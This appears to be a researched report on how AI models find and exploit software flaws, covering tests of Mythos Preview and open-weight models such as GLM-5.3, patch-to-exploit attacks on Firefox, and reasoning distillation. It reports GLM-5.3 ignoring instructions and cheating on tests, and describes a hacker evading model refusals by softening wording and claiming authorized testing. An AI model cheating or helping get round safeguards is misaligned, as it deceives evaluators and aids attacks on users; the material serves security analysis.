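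When the models received the whole file, none of the 80 answers was fully correct. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest on OpenBSD, mentioning the right function in all eight runs but only once as its main finding. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time, and on FreeBSD it usually named a different function before the right one.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. A few answers on the OpenBSD flaw were complete, including one each from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. In another run, DeepSeek R1 listed every part of the OpenBSD flaw but then concluded that the code was safe.

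Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked, which makes finding them much easier. This criticism is fair for the OpenBSD prompt but less so for the FreeBSD prompt, which explained what the function did but not what was wrong with it. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and could benefit from its main recommendation, which is to have conventional software pick out suspicious code for a model to examine.

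Vidoc Security, which also sells a security product, got better results with two of the same closed models. The company's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how a model first divided a file into chunks and separate copies of that model then examined one chunk each. The copies could look at other files to check suspected flaws. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth.

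Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw this way in all three runs, although it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. They had only partial success with two others, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. The two companies also used different prompts, so the chunks may not explain the whole improvement. But the results show that nobody has to pick out the right function by hand, because a scaffold can present every function in turn.

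*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, University College London, 2026) tested three models on six of the publicly known flaws, giving each model the right file and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's 2026 models. The models usually failed because they settled early on another plausible mistake in the same file.

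| Test | Code supplied | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | One function, with context | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | One function | Often partly correct, never fully | A few fully correct answers |
| Semgrep | Whole file | None fully correct | None fully correct |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, in chunks | Both models, every run | Opus 4.6 in every run, GPT-5.4 in none |
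| David and Gervais | Whole file | GPT-5.5 in 3 of 3 runs, Claude in 1, Kimi K2 in none | None |

None of these tests included Mythos Preview, because the testers had no access to it. With only three or eight attempts, it might also have missed the OpenBSD flaw, since Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The tests therefore show what other models can do in a few attempts, but not how much better Mythos Preview would do under the same conditions.

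### Scanning whole codebases

The search also includes finding the right file. Vidoc Security spent up to $30 per file, and at that price, scanning the roughly 35,000 files at the core of FreeBSD would cost about a million dollars. Anthropic dealt with this by having the model rank the files, while AISLE tried a model cheap enough to read all of them.

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner in which a model writes a security briefing on each file, uses the briefing to look for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times with a skeptical prompt. The team first tried it on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Three open-weight models found the flaw in six of nine runs, and wrongly reported it in only one of nine runs on the corrected file. The repeated reviews apparently removed most false alarms of this kind.

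The scanner did better than Semgrep's whole-file test on the same flaw, probably because its prompts included examples of common mistakes in this type of code. It could also report several findings per file, while Semgrep gave full marks only if the main finding was correct.

AISLE then scanned all 35,000 files in ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic reviews, and the team used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old that nobody had reported. FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was. All the team's scans and experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees.

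This is much better evidence for AISLE's argument than the test on isolated functions, because nobody told the model where to look and the flaws were new. But a closed model did the scan. The team tested open-weight models on the 26-year-old flaw only afterwards, giving them the right file, and the models found it in most runs. Since the scanner checks each file separately, these models would presumably have found the flaw in a full scan too, along with an unknown number of false alarms. The post does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw again, and it acknowledges that the scanner would miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

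A larger comparison from October 2026 also suggests that a model doesn't have to be large to be good at finding security flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of models and software on a real web service whose flaws were not public. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, found an average of 96 confirmed flaws per run, compared with 86.5 for GPT-5.5 and only 21 for Gemma 4, an open-weight model about the same size as Qwen. About 9% of Qwen's reports and 7% of GPT-5.5's were false or remained unconfirmed.

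The scaffold helped the weaker models most. A more detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions connect raised the number of flaws Gemma found from 13 to 25.5, while GPT-5.5's count stayed at 80. The best model found only 60% of the 265 known flaws in two runs. The study did not include any Mythos model, and flaws in a web service often differ in kind from those in an operating system. Its Qwen results also come from a newer model than the ones AISLE tested.

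### Confirming that a flaw is real

A weaker model can filter out many of its false alarms if it can run the program. Many serious flaws involve a program reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch, and a checking tool can detect this when it happens. If a model supplies an input that triggers the tool, there is little doubt that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in this way, and every one was real.

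Open-weight models can also do some of this work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system of fine-tuned open-weight models that produces inputs to demonstrate memory flaws. The system found five previously unreported flaws. General-purpose models did substantially worse in the same system, so someone without the fine-tuned models would find this work harder.

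Logic errors are harder to confirm. A program doesn't crash when its login page lets the wrong person in, so somebody has to work out what it was supposed to do. A better model can save a lot of human labor here. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes from public evidence that Mythos Preview produces fewer false positives than earlier models and is better at judging how serious a flaw is.

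Mythos Preview still made mistakes. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber on its products. The rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones. Other AI tools had already checked curl's code, so there may have been few vulnerabilities left to find.

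### Writing the exploit

The gap between Mythos Preview and earlier models is clearest in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs web page code, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in 250 trials and gained partial control in 29 more.

Two details make this contrast less dramatic than it sounds. First, the trials left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so a working exploit in the test would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine. Second, Anthropic found that almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws. Without those two, Mythos Preview achieved full control in only 4.4% of trials, or 11 of 250. It still gained at least partial control in 85%, compared with under 8% for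 Opus 4.6. The figure of 181 therefore mostly measures how reliably the model could pick out and use the two best flaws, which still matters because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

Another Anthropic test measured how well models both find and exploit flaws in the same programs. Each model ran once from each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded each run by its worst crash, from a simple crash (level 1) to complete control of the program (level 5).

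| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many simple crashes, but it was the only one to achieve complete control. A crash is not always a vulnerability, and one run of Mythos Preview may have used more computing power. Even so, as in the Firefox result, the gain was moderate in finding flaws and large in exploiting them.

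Outside tests also show that the model was a clear advance. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated company networks that have no active defenders. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one such attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second attack that no model had finished before.

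AISLE's evidence on exploits is much weaker. Its team told seven of the small models which defenses FreeBSD lacked and asked how someone might exploit the flaw. The models gave plausible outlines, and some suggested ways around the main practical obstacle that differed from Mythos Preview's. But no model wrote an exploit, and nobody tested whether the suggestions would work. Fort acknowledges that this creative engineering may be what sets Mythos Preview apart, though he expects the gap to narrow if small models get tools.

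Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, several thousand times. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. Its only successful attacks required the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

### Which stages needed the new model

gpt-oss-20b, which had been available to download since August 2025, could recognize a simple flaw in selected code, so that task did not require Mythos Preview. A cheap model found new flaws in FreeBSD, and Opus 4.6 found the subtle flaw in OpenBSD after a scaffold divided up the file, so searching did not always require Mythos Preview either. However, open-weight models gave a fully correct answer on the OpenBSD flaw only when someone had already selected the function. Mythos Preview probably made searching and confirming more efficient, but a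 patient defender with a good scaffold could already do much of that work.

Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organizations in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. It is unclear how much of this increase came from Claude Mythos being better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had also given selected companies and open-source developers up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

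Exploiting the flaws was harder, especially without expert help. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance. Anthropic employees with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and have a working one the next morning. So earlier models may have been capable enough to help a skilled attacker write an exploit, but apparently not to help a novice do so.

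An attacker can skip the search for flaws, because developers announce vulnerabilities when they fix them and many computers go without the update for weeks or months. From a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. A small model that can only recognize flaws adds little to an attack on an announced flaw, because the announcement already identifies it.

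Anthropic's plans for its safeguards also distinguish between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. For models on general release, Anthropic said it would block most requests to develop exploits, but it noted that people often search for vulnerabilities for good reasons. Later in 2026 it went further with Fable 5, which it says has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Attackers could already download models capable of simple flaw-finding, so withholding Mythos Preview could not keep that ability from them. It could only delay their access to cheap, reliable exploit writing until an open-weight model could do the same.

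## How long closed models stay ahead on hacking: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at writing exploits. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). On broader sets of hacking tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. How much that lead helps defenders depends on how quickly they can fix software and get the fixes onto people's computers.

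### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, an evaluator gives open-weight and closed models the same test, finds the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one, and subtracts the release dates:

**lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with the same score**

*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to a general index of AI ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It scored about the same as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released on March 5, so the lag was 3.4 months. Among open-weight models that scored higher than any earlier one, the lag ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

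Estimates of the average general lag have stayed within a narrow range. Epoch AI, using its own index, put it at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The one-month difference is too small to show a trend because the scores are uncertain. In the May data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, and the top is above GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The errors in different models' scores are probably related, so the lag is less uncertain than this range makes it seem, but still too uncertain for a one-month difference to mean much.

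The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, even unintentionally, which would make the lag look shorter. But the private results may overstate the lag, because evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly.

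The lag also depends on how many tokens each model may use. Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by how long a human would need for the hardest tasks that a model can typically complete. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Since 2024 this measure has doubled about every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth as much as

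**5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) = 10 months**

of progress. Lyptus Research also estimates that open models trail by about 5.7 months. An attacker who spends five times as many tokens on an open-weight model could more than make up for that, provided the extra tokens help it as much as they helped GPT-5.3 Codex.

### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of how well open-weight and closed models hack. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were among the strongest open-weight models when they came out.

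One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The same models still matched when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, so raising the budget for every model did not noticeably change the lag.

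The other part used simulated computer networks. In the one AISI describes in most detail, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

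AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long task. If the cause was the length of the task, ordinary progress on long tasks would shorten the lag even without training on hacking. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show how either kind of model would do against a well-defended company.

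For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The new range of four to seven months is shorter but comes from only two models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, so its results are probably slightly below what an attacker could achieve.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if the model's failures are partly random, but not if it fails at the same step every time.

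### Five answers for one model

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Together with CAISI's rating of the model's overall ability, AISI's results and the general index, that gives five estimates of the lag:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
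| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The estimate from the narrow tasks is most relevant for attackers who want help with one piece of software at a time, while the estimate from the network is most relevant for those who want a model to run a whole attack alone.

All five estimates compare GLM-5.2 with models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with those two models in April 2026, and it warned that the lag for GLM-5.2 did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still far behind both models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web page code and measures how far it gets toward a full exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8,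 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their filters off, so their scores reflect what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security partners access. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using the models most capable of writing exploits.

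Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with others on three hacking benchmarks. The card lists Anthropic's scores under Fable 5, but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes them to Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
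| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding known flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Small models showed the same split when tested on Mythos Preview's discoveries. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was nevertheless close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Z.ai's setup seems to produce slightly higher scores than CAISI's. Z.ai measured 24% for GLM-5.2, three points more than CAISI did.

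GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 on ExploitGym shrinks when the models have more time. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploits and Kimi K3 completed 36, a ratio of almost three to one. With six hours, they completed 130 and 70, less than two to one. Z.ai adjusted the limits for how fast each model produces text, and GLM-5.3 is nearly three times as fast as Kimi K3. A short limit therefore penalizes Kimi K3 for its slowness, which would not matter to an attacker willing to wait.

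A high score on such a test may not mean that the model exploited the intended flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that, depending on the model, only 36% to 83% of successes on ExploitBench used that flaw. An attacker can use any flaw that works, but a defender can't tell from the score whether a model can exploit a particular one.

Outside testers broadly confirmed the improvement. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was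 Irregular's best result yet for an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it cheated. Evaluators therefore have to check how GLM-5.3 reached an answer as well as whether the answer is right.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on an index of hacking tests. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The lag looks shorter on exploit writing alone, because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it. The two measures can differ because a model may improve a lot at writing exploits and less at everything else. It is hard to say whether the lag has grown since AISI's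 study of GLM-5.2, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

### Gains from post-training

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3* that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage of training. The company calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai also let the model practice finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, so some improvement was presumably intended.

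This differs from OpenAI's result with gpt-oss, whose hacking scores barely rose after training on 264 puzzles. Z.ai's post-training was broader, covering software engineering, long tasks and hacking, and probably used far more computing power. Training on long tasks could also correct the poor handling of time and tools that limited gpt-oss. OpenAI's "worst case" therefore may not show how much a better-equipped team could improve an existing model.

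GLM-5.2's weights were public from June, so an organization with Z.ai's skill and resources could have started training a better hacking model from them before GLM-5.3 existed. For such an organization, the lag between published models overstates the wait for that capability. Most criminals could not do this training and would have to wait for someone else to publish such a model.

Z.ai's safeguards did little to prevent misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, but other evidence also suggests that Z.ai's safeguards are weak. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that even before GLM-5.3, hackers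 on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

When a developer fixes a flaw in open-source software, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between publication and update the patch gap. The gap used to be fairly safe because this work was slow and took rare skills. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

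Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several Claude models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web page code. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into working exploits in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two and Opus 4.6 produced one. The median patch gap for these fixes was 19 days. Mythos Preview also built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows fixes, at about $2,000 each, although Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code.

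In October, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of each release. Mozilla had described the fixes as ordinary improvements, so GLM-5.3 had to work out which concerned security. After one instruction, it worked without help.

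GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. In each case it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. This was harder than Anthropic's Firefox test, which gave the model each fix separately and used only one component of the browser.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early experiments and a realistic offline test environment. That is about $17,000 for each version. A criminal might need less preparation, but the first attack would probably cost well over $1,000.

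The six successes are also not fully independent. Against the most recent versions, every attack combined a flaw that had a published fix with the same unreported flaw, which GLM-5.3 used to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next version, so similar attacks should now be harder. Attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them too. But GLM-5.3 needed no unusual access or expert guidance to attack Firefox, which has 200 million users, and none of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

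Faster updates shorten the time an attacker has:

**time left to attack = time until the next update − time to build the exploit**

Each of the six Firefox versions was current for just under a week. If an attacker starts on release day and needs two days, people with a fully updated browser are exposed for nearly five days, until the next version arrives. Mozilla had already moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates between major versions. Ament and colleagues recommend going further by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

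### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic created Project Glasswing to give defenders time before attackers had a comparable model. By September, participants had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Firefox is the best-documented example. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, during a collaboration before Glasswing. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to both the model and much better techniques for directing models and filtering their reports.

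Even this effort did not make Firefox safe from GLM-5.3 in September and October. Fixing flaws faster also gives attackers more published fixes to study before users receive the updates, which can make the patch gap more dangerous. The fixes still reduce the number of flaws in the long run.

How much developers have repaired in most other software is unclear. The figure of 10,000 is the number of vulnerabilities participants found, not the number developers fixed. Anthropic reported in April that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found were still unpatched, and it does not seem to have updated that percentage since. Even a count of fixes would not show how many people are protected, because a fix protects nobody until people install it. The blog post *a year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and repair flaws quickly, and that the remaining difficulty is getting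 the repairs onto computers.

Access to the strongest models was limited for most of this period. On August 21, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes it harder to misuse. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Many defenders therefore did not get help from a model of this kind until the month GLM-5.3 came out.

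### Whether a few months are worth having

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren argues that governments should instead prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by making government and company systems more secure.

Uren's main example is a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions and claimed to be doing authorized security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, the AI companies' safeguards flagged ten violations, and the hacker got around refusals by softening the wording. Uren thinks an open-weight model that runs on a home computer could now do the same work.

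The example shows that closed models' safeguards did not stop this hacker, so an open-weight alternative would have made little difference. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Uren was writing in June, ten days after the release of GLM-5.2, which scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on CAISI's exploit test. Withholding Mythos Preview still kept a real capability from attackers then. By September, Uren's argument was much stronger for Mythos Preview, although GLM-5.3 remained well behind Mythos 5.

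People who value the delay mostly agree with Uren that it can't last. Toner's "adaptation buffer" and what AISI calls "preparation time" are both temporary. The dispute is over whether a temporary restriction is worth the trouble, and that depends on how much defenders can repair before it ends. Suppose they remove a fixed share r of the remaining exploitable flaws every month. After a lag of L months, the share left is

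**(1 − r)^L**

With invented values for r, the result is:

| Flaws removed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 52% | 32% | 20% |
| 2% | 92% | 87% | 82% |

Three extra months reduce the share of flaws that remain from about half to a third if defenders work quickly, but hardly matter if they work slowly. A browser that updates itself is closer to the first row, while medical devices and industrial control systems are closer to the second because their owners can often install updates only during planned maintenance. For those systems, only a delay of years would make a large difference, and no recent measurement suggests that closed models will stay ahead for that long.

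Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems, safeguards prevented it from using the leading US models for the work, so it used GLM-5.2. A delay is more useful if the people who have to repair software can use the strongest models during it. Anthropic's wider access in August was meant to allow this.

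## Distilling the reasoning of large models into small ones

The open-weight models that come closest to the best closed ones, such as GLM-5.3, are too large for most home computers. Developers can pass some of a large model's ability to a smaller one through distillation, which means training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. The same model did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions. Later research helps explain the difference, finding that ways of reasoning fit into a small model much more easily than facts do.

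### How DeepSeek taught small models to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and often checks its work or tries another approach. DeepSeek trained its large model R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to do this mainly through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the approaches that worked become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used the large model to teach smaller ones:

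1. A version of R1 wrote several solutions to each of many problems, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. DeepSeek kept the correct solutions and discarded those that were hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples.
3. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. It fine-tuned six existing open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the full set of 804,745 examples.

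In the last step, the small model (the student) learns to continue the large model's (the teacher's) solution one token at a time. If q is the problem and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the solution, training reduces

**loss = −[log P(y₁ | q) + log P(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]**

Each P is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, so the loss falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's next token. The training examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion.

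The table compares three of the students with two closed models from 2024. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
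| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, and the 32-billion-parameter student scored about seven points lower at a twentieth of the size. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of only 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without this distillation. That is Alibaba's own chat version and may not be exactly the version DeepSeek started from, but a gain of about 46 points leaves little doubt that the training worked.

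DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, without a teacher's solutions. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. It also scored lower on the science questions (55.0% against 62.1%) and on programming (40.2% against 57.2%).

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning only works on problems the model can sometimes solve. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, it drew 16 attempts at each question and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average:

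**advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards**

If all 16 attempts fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing about which approach to prefer. If a small model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. For a stronger model that succeeds one time in five, the chance is 97%. In distillation, the student doesn't have to find the solution because the teacher has already written it out.

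DeepSeek also reports that in its early reinforcement learning experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a somewhat larger one tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and their scores did not improve. Reinforcement learning can still help small models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME with it, compared with 7.9% for the model's ordinary version, though the distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%.

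Distillation still depends on someone building the large model first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond existing capabilities may require larger models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation is therefore much more useful to developers who are catching up than to those at the frontier.

### A thousand worked solutions

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few examples are needed to distill reasoning into a smaller model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model write a solution to each. Then they chose 1,000 well-formatted, difficult and varied examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 data-center chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

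The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. When the software added the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning to keep it from stopping too early, the model often found a mistake, and its score reached 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so this last gain is two more correct answers. Forcing the model to continue more than a few times did not help further and could send it into loops.

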